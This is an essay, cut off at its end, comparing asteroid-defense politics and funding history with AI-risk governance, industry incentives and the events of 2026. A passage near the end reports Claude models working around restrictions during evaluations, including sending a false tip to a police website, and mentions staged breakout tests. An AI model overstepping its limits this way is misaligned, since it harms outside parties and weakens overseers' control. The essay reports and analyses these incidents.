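By then Teller had lost the argument among the specialists. At a conference in Erice, Sicily, in April 1993, he insisted that the closing statement endorse nuclear experiments. Shoemaker opposed him, as did all the Spaceguard astronomers and Pete Worden, the US Air Force colonel who had organized the meeting with Teller's support. The compromise said that "many of us" believed construction and testing could wait until a specific threat appeared, and according to Morrison, "many" meant nearly everyone except Teller.

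Teller got a warmer welcome in September 1994 at Chelyabinsk-70, a closed Russian city where weapons designers were also looking for other work. Wood told about 150 Russian scientists that no treaty prohibited peaceful nuclear explosions in space. He was wrong, because the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions there.

The laboratories gained very little in the end, though research on asteroid defense continued. The physicist John Remo spent about ten years collecting meteorites. Starting in 2000, he tested samples on a machine at Sandia National Laboratories that imitates the X-rays of a nuclear explosion. He paid for much of this with profits from a laser business, and the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme later contributed. A 2013 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity still found enthusiasm at the weapons laboratories. But no country has tested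 a nuclear weapon on an asteroid, and nobody built the standing force of ten nuclear missiles that Sawyer described as one of the workshop's options.

### Astronomers who wanted telescopes

Astronomers also stood to gain, as critics noticed. Times Higher Education's *Threats from deep space require deep thinking* (1999) called an asteroid search "a useful wheeze" for getting money to study the solar system. That year Clark Chapman, on a page kept by the Southwest Research Institute, took care to say that he was not one of the astronomers building search telescopes and had received no funding to study the hazard.

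The suspicion has some basis. *Asteroid Threat Discussed by U.S. Congress* (Cowing, 2002) reports that Joseph Burns of Cornell asked for a telescope costing $125 million to $150 million at a House hearing in October 2002. This telescope, the future Rubin, would find 100,000 exploding stars as well as asteroids, and Burns represented a committee of planetary scientists who wanted it for much more than defense. Still, if astronomers had exaggerated the number of asteroids, the telescopes they asked for would have exposed the error by counting them. Astronomers themselves halved the estimated number of asteroids over 1 km.

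Nobody at the hearing argued against looking for asteroids, but nobody was eager to pay for it. Burns thought NASA and the National Science Foundation should share the cost of the telescope, but NASA did not want to be responsible for ground-based telescopes. Worden, by then a general, told the committee that when he brought up an event that happens once in 100 million years, his superiors tended to leave it out of the current budget. If the defense establishment had wanted asteroids to replace the Soviet Union as a threat, a general as enthusiastic as Worden should have had an easier time getting money.

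The military did contribute useful equipment for watching the sky. The Air Force developed the technology behind LINEAR, the survey that soon found more asteroids than any other. According to Phoenix New Times, Arizona's asteroid hunters felt robbed, because they had worked for years on tiny budgets and had just become famous when LINEAR overtook them.

### Mellor's critique

Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, thinks the astronomers were less innocent than this makes them sound. *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor 2007) describes how a small group of astronomers promoted the danger of asteroids for about twenty years and kept meeting Star Wars scientists, although weapons in space worried them. Mellor attributes this to the story they told, in which asteroids were a threat from the sky that technology could defeat, as in science fiction. A story that begins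 this way seems incomplete without a weapon at the end. Mellor calls this effect a "narrative imperative" and argues that it drew astronomers towards military solutions and so helped to make war in space respectable.

Several facts support this account. Morrison's group took the name Spaceguard from a novel. In the early 1990s the Defense Department budgeted for Clementine, a spacecraft meant to test sensors on a flight past the asteroid Geographos. In 2002 Worden still recommended it as a model for missions that serve both the military and science. The asteroid hazard also became an argument in the debate about nuclear disarmament. When a group of prominent figures endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, a critic in Scientific American complained that NASA's 2007 report on deflecting asteroids amounted to a weak case against that goal.

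The astronomers do not seem to have published a reply to Mellor, but Morrison's notes from four years earlier contain much of what they could have said. The astronomers told the weapons scientists at Los Alamos that their target was harmless, and at Erice they refused to endorse tests. Morrison told Sawyer in 1992 that people who found a dangerous asteroid would have decades to respond and no need to rush to build missiles. Mellor could answer that scientists can lend a project respectability just by sharing a platform with its backers, even while arguing against it. That is hard to disprove, but it leaves the astronomers no way to discuss deflection without it counting against them. It is also odd, if the story really demanded a weapon, that DART, the first spacecraft to move an asteroid, carried no explosives.

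Morrison, in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth*, recalls that Teller and the astronomer Carl Sagan, bitter opponents over Star Wars, both supported a survey. They could agree on it because it threatened neither man's plans. Teller went on to argue for bigger bombs, and Sagan for space exploration.

### What AI companies have at stake

Los Alamos would have gained from a response to asteroids, whereas AI companies could lose from a response to AI risk and have far more money involved. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) gives the capital spending planned for 2026 as about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent company Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, though some of it is unrelated to AI. At $740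 billion a year, the four companies would spend $50 million, the price of the six telescopes in the 1992 plan, about every 36 minutes.

Most of this money goes into data centers, which companies must build before they can earn anything from them. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. They are counting on customers to buy much more AI. A rule that delays a new model also delays income from those sales, but the lease payments on the data centers stay the same.

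Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 gave members of the public a stake in the company too. The Associated Press reported that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, and that the price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, a law that made investors expect a tenth less profit from Anthropic would have cost its shareholders about $175 billion. They would have noticed that loss immediately, even though nobody could observe the catastrophe the law had prevented.

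But new shareholders cannot simply outvote cautious managers. A trust whose members may not directly own company stock elects most of Anthropic's board, and a holding company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which should make it easier for them to accept a slowdown, though the company still has to raise money and pay its staff.

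In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot to lose organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. AI fits the theory well, because a few companies would bear most of the cost of strict rules while billions of people would share the benefit. With asteroids, the only small groups with much at stake favored action.

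In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, to regulate the largest AI models. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky. Some academics and members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so the companies' lobbying cannot fully explain the veto.

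The companies' supporters then turned to elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI rules. In the November midterms the industry's groups did poorly despite having more money, and the pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). This was only one election, and the companies have enough money to spend on many more.

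Companies also control much of the evidence about their models. Other observatories could take their own measurements of asteroid 2024 YR4. Outsiders can test a released AI model, but they need the company's permission to study an unreleased one or to see how a model behaves inside the company. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other organizations allow it to remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These arrangements are much better than nothing, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, and is most likely to do so when the findings are worst.

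### An industry that warns about its own product

Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer, whereas many people in the AI industry warn that their own technology could be dangerous. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

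Within weeks, on September 18, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from limiting supply and raising prices. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Even if the suit fails, company lawyers now have a good reason to advise against any private agreement to slow down.

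The companies have not visibly slowed down on their own either. On November 18 Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, although Hassabis had supported the September call. A company that stops alone loses customers to the others and may not delay the dangerous system by much, so its leaders can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. But insincere leaders would behave the same way, so the September call is weak evidence of what any of the companies would accept.

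In November Amodei proposed a law with compulsory testing and a waiting period before much stronger models help to build their successors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge is plausible for compulsory testing, because a test that costs $10 million hardly matters to a company worth over a trillion dollars but could bankrupt a small one. It is a poor fit for the waiting period, since only a company near the front has a much stronger model to delay. An established company might still gain if the rules kept newcomers from catching up, so the details of the law matter more than who proposed it.

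People who take the danger more seriously than Sacks also distrust the company. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The organizers objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that in February it dropped its promises to pause on its own if necessary. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers want AI to develop faster and others want it to stop, so they probably agree that Anthropic is inconsistent but not on what it should do instead. Investors do not seem to have been put off, since the shares rose 17% on their first day of trading.

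The warnings have helped in some ways. An official who might laugh at a philosopher's fears has to take them more seriously when they come from the people building the systems, particularly if a slowdown would cost those people money. In the early 1990s, people warning about asteroids had to get past what a congressional aide called the "giggle factor", and they had no comparable industry to vouch for them. The employees' letter seems to me the strongest evidence of sincerity, because its more than 1,100 signers have less to gain from positioning than a chief executive does.

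The same warnings make it harder to agree on a remedy. A company that describes its product as powerful enough to be dangerous is also advertising it, and the public cannot easily tell the warning from the advertisement. When companies propose rules, they tend to choose ones they can accept. People who oppose all rules can then dismiss the whole subject as a sales pitch, as Sacks nearly did.

Like AI companies, weapons scientists and astronomers warned about a hazard from which they hoped to benefit, and outsiders could check their claims. The historical record did not support Wood's figure of hundreds of deaths a year, while other observatories confirmed the astronomers' orbits. Checking AI companies' claims depends mostly on people like METR's six, and on whether they can publish a result that the company dislikes.

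### The surgery and the asteroid

Nobody wants an asteroid to hit Earth, but many people want more powerful AI, including some who think it could kill everyone. Nick Bostrom gives the argument for taking that chance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). As *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* summarizes it, the aim is to give people as many years of healthy life as possible, and everyone now alive will die if nothing changes. If a superintelligent system could cure ageing and disease, building it would be like risky surgery on a patient with a fatal condition, and even a high chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting.

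To illustrate the argument with made-up numbers, suppose a person expects to live another 40 years, and superintelligence would either kill them at once or give them 1,000 more years. The gamble gives more years on average as long as the chance of death is below 96%, since 4% of 1,000 is 40. If success would only double the 40 years to 80, the limit falls to 50%. The limit depends almost entirely on how many years success would give, which is even harder to estimate than the risk.

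Someone who accepts the gamble may still want to delay it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, and a year's delay would deprive them of their chance of a cure. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and the benefit of success is so large that years of ordinary life hardly count in comparison. A year's delay then saves more people than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Two people can therefore agree with the surgery comparison and still disagree about a pause, because only one of them expects a year of safety research to lower the risk that much.

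The comparison leaves out people who have not been born. They would never live if everyone died, so anyone who gives their lives much weight will think a few years' delay worthwhile for even a slight reduction in the risk. The comparison also leaves out consent. A patient decides about their own operation after hearing how many earlier patients survived it, whereas a few AI companies would be imposing an unprecedented risk on everyone while standing to profit from it.

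Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Bostrom on X with a mocking parable, the "Asteroid of Immortality". In it, AI is an asteroid heading for Earth, and the people who expect it to bring eternal life reason like cult members. The parable is effective because it removes everything familiar about AI and leaves only the hope of eternal life. People who learned that an asteroid was coming would want very good evidence before they let it hit them in the hope of a cure.

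But the parable assumes that the collision would be fatal, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI would be. Unlike an asteroid, AI is also already useful. People pay for it to write software and answer questions, so its supporters have some evidence of benefits, although a good chatbot is little evidence about whether anyone will cure ageing.

Yudkowsky's asteroid is also coming whether or not anybody wants it, while a superintelligent system will exist only if people build it. That should make AI easier to stop, since it would take no spacecraft. But governments or companies would have to decide to give up something that investors have paid for and customers want, and no one has ever had to make such a decision about an asteroid.

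## Events that prompt action: Shoemaker-Levy 9, later alarms and AI incidents

People who want government action on AI risk often hope that some event will prompt it, as comet Shoemaker-Levy 9's collision with Jupiter in July 1994 supposedly did for asteroids. If the collision made the difference, we would expect Congress and NASA to have done little about asteroids before it and much more soon afterwards.

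### Before the comet

Specialists had understood the danger for more than a decade by then. In July 1981 Eugene Shoemaker chaired a NASA workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, whose estimates of the risk were close to those that Chapman and Morrison published in 1994. Chapman (1998) writes in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that the workshop's 90-page draft report was never published. After interviewing several of the people involved, he concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work to finish it, though one participant had worried that talk of nuclear weapons in space would make the Cold War more dangerous. In 1988 the organizers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and Morrison on the present-day hazard, then let them put up a poster instead.

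Oberhaus reports in *The Underfunded, Disorganized Plan to Save Earth from the Next Giant Asteroid* that an asteroid about 300 m wide passed within half a million miles of Earth on March 23, 1989, and that astronomers discovered it only eight days later. NASA's press release called it a near miss and claimed that the asteroid would have hit Earth if it had arrived six hours earlier, an exaggeration that made headlines around the world. Chapman points out that the claim was wrong because the asteroid's orbit does not quite cross Earth's, and that many asteroids pass much closer without anyone noticing. Oberhaus is also wrong to suppose that few people would have survived an impact, since an asteroid of this size carries less than a hundredth of the energy that Morrison's group thought would cause a global famine.

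Chapman and Morrison published a popular book that year with a chapter on the hazard, and Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff members. One of them, Terry Dawson, worked for George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the House science committee. When the aerospace engineers' society lobbied for a better search, Dawson drafted the committee's instructions to NASA. The committee called it "only prudent" to assess the threat and prepare to deal with it. Chapman thinks the book was a critical influence, but he wrote the chapter himself, and nobody can separate the book's effect from that of the headlines. He dates the committee's text to September 26, 1990. Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, dates it to 1991, probably because it was part of NASA's authorization bill for 1991.

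NASA did what the committee asked and little more. It printed only a few copies of the reports on finding and stopping asteroids and issued no press release. In 1992 it offered $1.5 million for better searches, but less than $500,000 was left when it awarded the money in 1993. Wesley Huntress, who ran its space science programme, thought the work competed with the research he preferred.

Officials who took the hazard seriously also risked ridicule. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids in a speech, columnists made fun of him. At the House hearing on March 24, 1993, Brown felt he had to explain why Congress should care, and conceded that "none of our friends, relatives, or constituents" had ever died this way. By then Congress had made its request, received a plan and held a hearing, all without the comet, but it had not provided the money.

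### The week at Jupiter

Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 in early 1993, a year in which the Shoemakers say they received nothing from NASA. Astronomers soon calculated that its fragments would hit Jupiter in July 1994, and in August 1993 Morrison and colleagues predicted that the collision would draw public attention to the hazard of impacts on Earth.

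Shoemaker-Levy 9's impacts on Jupiter left dark spots as big as Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. Hubble Space Telescope pictures spread over the new World Wide Web, and the story filled front pages for a week. Comets and asteroids hit Jupiter at least a thousand times more often than Earth, so the collision gave astronomers little reason to change their estimate of the danger, but it made the danger easier for other people to imagine. Chapman thinks the subject might have languished without it.

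Before the last fragment had hit, the House science committee amended its version of NASA's authorization bill to require that all objects over 1 km that cross Earth's orbit be catalogued within ten years, "to the extent practicable". In August NASA announced an eight-member committee under Shoemaker, which was to deliver a plan by February 1, 1995.

The plan reached Congress six months late, partly because Shoemaker was again too busy, but it was much cheaper than the one from 1992. NASA's *Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* recommended using two telescopes of about 2 m, one already under construction, along with better detectors and existing telescopes, at a cost of $24 million over five years. The search would find 60 to 70% of the large objects by the end of 2006 and more than 90% five years later. At NASA's spending at the time, about $1 million a year, it would find only about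 25% in ten years and would not reach 90% until the middle of the 21st century.

In August 1995, thirteen months after the impacts, NASA sent Congress the plan but recommended against carrying it out because money was short. The plan was all the comet had led to for the search, and the public had lost interest in the comet by then. Republicans had also taken control of the House, so Brown no longer chaired the committee and Dawson had left. Nobody held a hearing on the plan.

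### The alarm of March 1998

Two bright comets, Hyakutake in 1996 and Hale-Bopp in 1997, helped revive NASA's interest. Its space science office adopted the goal of finding 90% of the hazardous asteroids over 1 km within ten years, but with hardly any funding. Early in 1998 Carl Pilcher, the acting head of solar system exploration, appointed a panel to review the search and scheduled its meeting for March 17.

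Six days before that meeting, Brian Marsden, the director of the Minor Planet Center, announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 was "virtually certain" to pass closer than the Moon in October 2028 and had a small chance of hitting Earth. Newspapers reported that it was a mile wide. The next day astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) put the chance at zero, and JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) gives the distance as about 960,000 km. Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* (1998) attributes the correction to an eight-year-old photograph that another team at JPL found within a day.

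The alarm was avoidable even without the photograph. On a page kept by the Southwest Research Institute (1998), Chapman complained that astronomers could have shown that the asteroid's chance of hitting Earth was far below 1 in 10,000, the chance that some unknown asteroid of that size would hit before 2028. According to *1997XF11 status 12June98* (1998), JPL's scientists needed less than an hour to calculate that the asteroid's chance was practically zero.

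Even so, the false alarm led to a hearing, which Shoemaker's plan had not done. Sawyer, in *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*, quoted an astronomer at the clearinghouse that had issued the alert, who hoped the episode would be a "wake-up call". Ten weeks later, on May 21, the House space subcommittee held a hearing on asteroids. According to *Asteroids* (1998), NASA's summary of the hearing, the Republican chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, complained that NASA could find $50 million to transmit pictures of Earth but not the few million that Shoemaker's plan required. Another member asked whether a calamity would have to happen before anyone took the matter seriously.

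Pilcher promised that NASA would find 90% of the large objects within a decade. He told the subcommittee that the search budget had doubled to $3 million and that NASA was following every recommendation in the Shoemaker plan except the one for a new 2 m telescope. A Los Alamos physicist told the members that the budget was still a third to a half too small. Chapman, writing in October, had not yet seen the new money, though NASA had opened an office at JPL in July to coordinate the search.

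So the comet's most useful effect was probably Shoemaker's plan. When the false alarm revived Congress's interest, NASA had a cheap, detailed proposal it could adopt almost in full.

NASA had already adopted the 90% target when *Deep Impact* opened in May 1998 and *Armageddon* in July, so the two films, which Toby Ord counted as luck, don't explain it. They did make the danger familiar, and Chapman thought few people remained unaware of it afterwards. One Associated Press reporter kept pursuing an unfounded theory that Marsden had raised the alarm to publicize one of the films.

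The order of events also explains why different sources date the 90% goal to 1994, 1995 or 1998. The 1994 amendment called for finding all the large objects and gave no percentage, although Morrison later remembered it as asking for 90%. In its 1995 plan, Shoemaker's committee expected to reach 90%, but only after fifteen years. NASA's own strategy set a goal of 90% in ten years, which Pilcher promised to the House in 1998. JPL's *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects* (2018) and Landis and colleagues both call the goal a request from Congress, which leaves out NASA's part in it.

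### Spending

NASA's budgets are even harder to connect with the comet. The figures below are in millions of dollars. The 1995 figure comes from Shoemaker's committee, the 1998 figure from Pilcher, the 2005 to 2019 figures from Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), and the 2023 figure from the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

| Year | What happened | NASA's spending on NEOs |
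|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Shoemaker's committee delivers its plan | about 1 |
| 1998 | Alarm over 1997 XF11, House hearing, two films | 3 |
| 2005 | Congress extends the search to 140 m | under 4 |
| 2009 | A White House panel suggests sending astronauts to an asteroid | 3.7 |
| 2012 | NASA receives its first large increase in full | 20.4 |
| 2013 | Chelyabinsk explosion | 20.5 |
| 2014 | NASA plans to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon | 40.5 |
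| 2019 | DART takes most of the budget | 157 |
| 2023 | First full budget year after DART's impact | 138 |

Spending passed $20 million only in 2012, eighteen years after the comet. Dreier, who runs space policy at the Planetary Society, looks for a political cause because the arguments for the search had not changed since 2005. Both early increases came with plans to send astronauts to an asteroid. The next came with DART, which Congress began funding before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thinks Congress did so mainly because the Maryland laboratory that managed DART had no other planetary mission lined up.

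The explosion over Chelyabinsk seems more likely than the comet to have prompted action, because it hurt people, but Dreier reports that officials had already settled on the larger budget request that followed it. On February 15, 2013, an object about 20 m wide blew up high above the Russian city, and the shock wave injured at least 1,200 people. That month, according to Open Philanthropy (2013), two Democrats on the House space subcommittee called for more spending in the Washington Post, and its Republican chairman announced a hearing. The White House then asked for twice as much money for 2014.

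It is doubtful that the explosion even helped the request through Congress. Congress approved the full amount, but NASA also received its full requests for 2012 and 2013, after receiving only $7.8 million of the $20.8 million requested for 2011.

The alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4 also led to a House hearing. According to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan*, members spent much of it on a proposal to cut NASA's science programmes by 47%. Alarms have reliably led to hearings and goals, but large sums came when asteroid work fit something that NASA or members of Congress already wanted to do.

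In April 2029 the asteroid Apophis, which is larger than the Empire State Building, will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth and be visible to the naked eye. Astronomers have known about the pass for years, but NASA's budget request for 2026 proposed ending the mission it had considered sending to Apophis, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

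### What people feared before the comet

Public opinion could have changed before the budget did. Paul Slovic first surveyed people about asteroids shortly after *Newsweek* put the danger on its cover in November 1992. He and a colleague gave 200 University of Oregon students seven pages of news articles and asked them to rate 24 hazards. Only about 25% had heard of the danger from asteroids before. They ranked impacts 14th for risk to the American public, below earthquakes and hurricanes but above floods and air travel.

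Only 6% of the students expected a catastrophic impact within 50 years, and 35% thought one would come more than 1,000 years from now. The students also read that scientists expect such an impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, and 38% agreed that this meant no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years, although an impact is as likely next year as in any other year. The students gave modest support to a search for asteroids and mostly opposed weapons in space, even to deflect one. The general public was probably less worried, since the students had just read about the danger.

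Morrison and colleagues found reasons in earlier research to expect either calm or concern about asteroids. People tend to fear natural hazards less than technological ones because they think of nature as benign, and most take precautions only after living through a disaster. But scientists could point to the extinction of the dinosaurs, and people tend to want action against dangers that are catastrophic and beyond their control. People's greater fear of technological hazards is a reason to expect concern about AI, which people make and could decide not to make.

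But the same research found that people judge a technology by its benefits and by whether they trust those who run it. They feared nuclear power because they saw little benefit in it. They accepted X-rays and prescription drugs, which can also do serious harm, because they trusted doctors. Opinion about AI could go either way. People may accept a chatbot that helps them with their work, as they accept medicines, but see a data center that raises their electricity bill much as they see nuclear power.

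### Why there may be no alarm for AI

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody should wait for an event to show that it is time to act. He expected people to disagree until very near the end about how close the world was to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

He starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Each student saw calm faces and did not want to seem frightened.

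Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works because it removes this embarrassment. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a bell, but everyone hears the bell and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The comet had much the same effect on concern about asteroids. It added little evidence about the danger to Earth, but it made people like Quayle much harder to laugh at. Still, an alarm only makes it acceptable to act, and Congress was slow to do so.

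For AI, Yudkowsky expects only ambiguous warning signs. New technologies have often looked decades away to the people about to build them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. At a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

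Achievements don't settle the matter either, because experts can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people revised their views of chess as well as of computers. Yudkowsky observes that the signs leading researchers said would convince them, such as seeing how to build AGI with their current tools, would appear only when AGI was nearly finished. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that "You can either act despite that, or not act."

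One reader objected that people obey fire alarms partly because they practised doing so as children. On this view, people could choose an AI achievement in advance, even a fairly arbitrary one, and rehearse what they would do when it came. This resembles the proposal, discussed earlier, that optimists and pessimists should agree beforehand which events would change their minds.

Another reply is that people may not need to agree about when AGI will arrive. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* contrasts an alarm with a warning shot, an event that shows the danger itself, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. In its example, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have been an alarm if people had widely agreed that general reasoning would soon follow, but they had not. In July 2026, according to AFP, Huawei and another Chinese company announced that their systems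 had scored 100% on that year's problems, and people can still interpret that result as they like.

### The events of 2026

Yudkowsky imagined that near the end there might be a flood of papers in which AI met "really interesting and fundamental and scary cognitive challenges", and that people would still disagree. The autumn of 2026 looked a lot like that. In October, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day.

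Computers have checked every step, so nobody can reasonably dispute the results, but people disagree about what they mean for the future. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier put superintelligence most of a decade away, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. AI's speed in mathematics was a major reason. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil still gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

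Yudkowsky was right that the disagreement would last, but he seems to have been too pessimistic about embarrassment. After the employees' letter and the company heads' call for a slowdown, few people need to feel foolish for saying that AGI may be near.

Anthropic described something closer to a warning shot on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and in-house work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where it ended up in spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month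 delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Like the comet, these incidents did people little or no harm, and nobody disputes the basic facts, since the company reported them itself. But they were small, and people who already worry about AI see a system that evades limits where others see a software fault that the company has dealt with.

Officials responded fastest to the findings about cryptography. In late November Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on codes designed to resist quantum computers, and a panel of cryptographers concluded that the US standards still held. Anthropic and OpenAI had also told the government about separate, unpublished weaknesses in codes now in use. Within days US officials urged a faster switch to newer codes, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption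 threat...* (December 2026). The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies' joint statement of December 5 announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings.

The officials could move quickly because protecting codes was already their job and replacements existed. NASA was in a similar position in 1998, when it had Shoemaker's plan available. The drawback is that the weaknesses are secret, so the public has to trust the companies and agencies about how serious they are.

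President Trump's statements changed over the same months. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

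As with the comet, the order of events matters. The task force came two days before the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, five days before Anthropic's report and almost seven weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so none of those can have prompted it. Two events came early enough to have done so, though neither is a proven cause. One was the company heads' call for a slowdown, and the other was a September summit with China, after which the two countries began a dialogue on AI.

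There is little polling on whether these events changed public opinion. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic compared its staff with US adults. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do and disagreed mostly about what would come next. But both groups answered in August, before the autumn's events.

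AI was newly prominent as an issue in the November midterm elections, but candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. This fits the older research on hazards, in which people act on harm they have already felt. Transformer concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests, but judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before.

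### What made the comet persuasive

Anyone with a small telescope could see the marks Shoemaker-Levy 9 left on Jupiter. Astronomers had announced the date of the collision more than a year ahead, so it also gave people reason to trust them. Hardly anyone disputed what a similar impact would do to Earth. The collision killed nobody, and no company had a product to defend.

The proofs of 2026 share several of these advantages, but they show ability, and inferring danger from ability takes a long and disputed argument. The comet required no such argument, because the damage on Jupiter was the damage that people feared on Earth. The equivalent for AI would be observing a catastrophe in another civilization from a safe distance.

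The nearest substitute in AI for an event like the comet's collision with Jupiter is a staged test, in which evaluators put a model in a simulated laboratory and record whether it tries to break out. If it does, sceptics can reply that the testers designed the situation and got the behavior they were looking for, an objection nobody could make about the comet.

An AI incident that did real damage would be easier to see and harder to dismiss, but it would start a fight over blame between the company, its customers and whoever should have been supervising them. The Chelyabinsk meteor injured more than a thousand people without starting such a fight. Lawmakers would also be tempted to prevent only that kind of incident. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, they might protect power grids without regulating the development of more capable models.

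The response to an event also depends a lot on who is in office when it comes. Brown was ready for the comet in July 1994, but he no longer ran the committee when Shoemaker's plan arrived. Rohrabacher, from the other party, took up the cause in 1998. He could do so easily because asteroid defense has long had support from both parties, as Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* notes. In January 2027 the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, and WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Any law that follows will need the signature of a president who opposes robust regulation, or enough votes to override his veto.

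## DART and the question of a tested remedy

For thirty years the asteroid programme consisted almost entirely of searching. Engineers had several ideas for moving an asteroid off a collision course with Earth, but they had not tried any of them until DART hit Dimorphos in 2022. Nobody has run a comparable test for advanced AI, and it isn't obvious what one would be.

### Turning a small push into a miss

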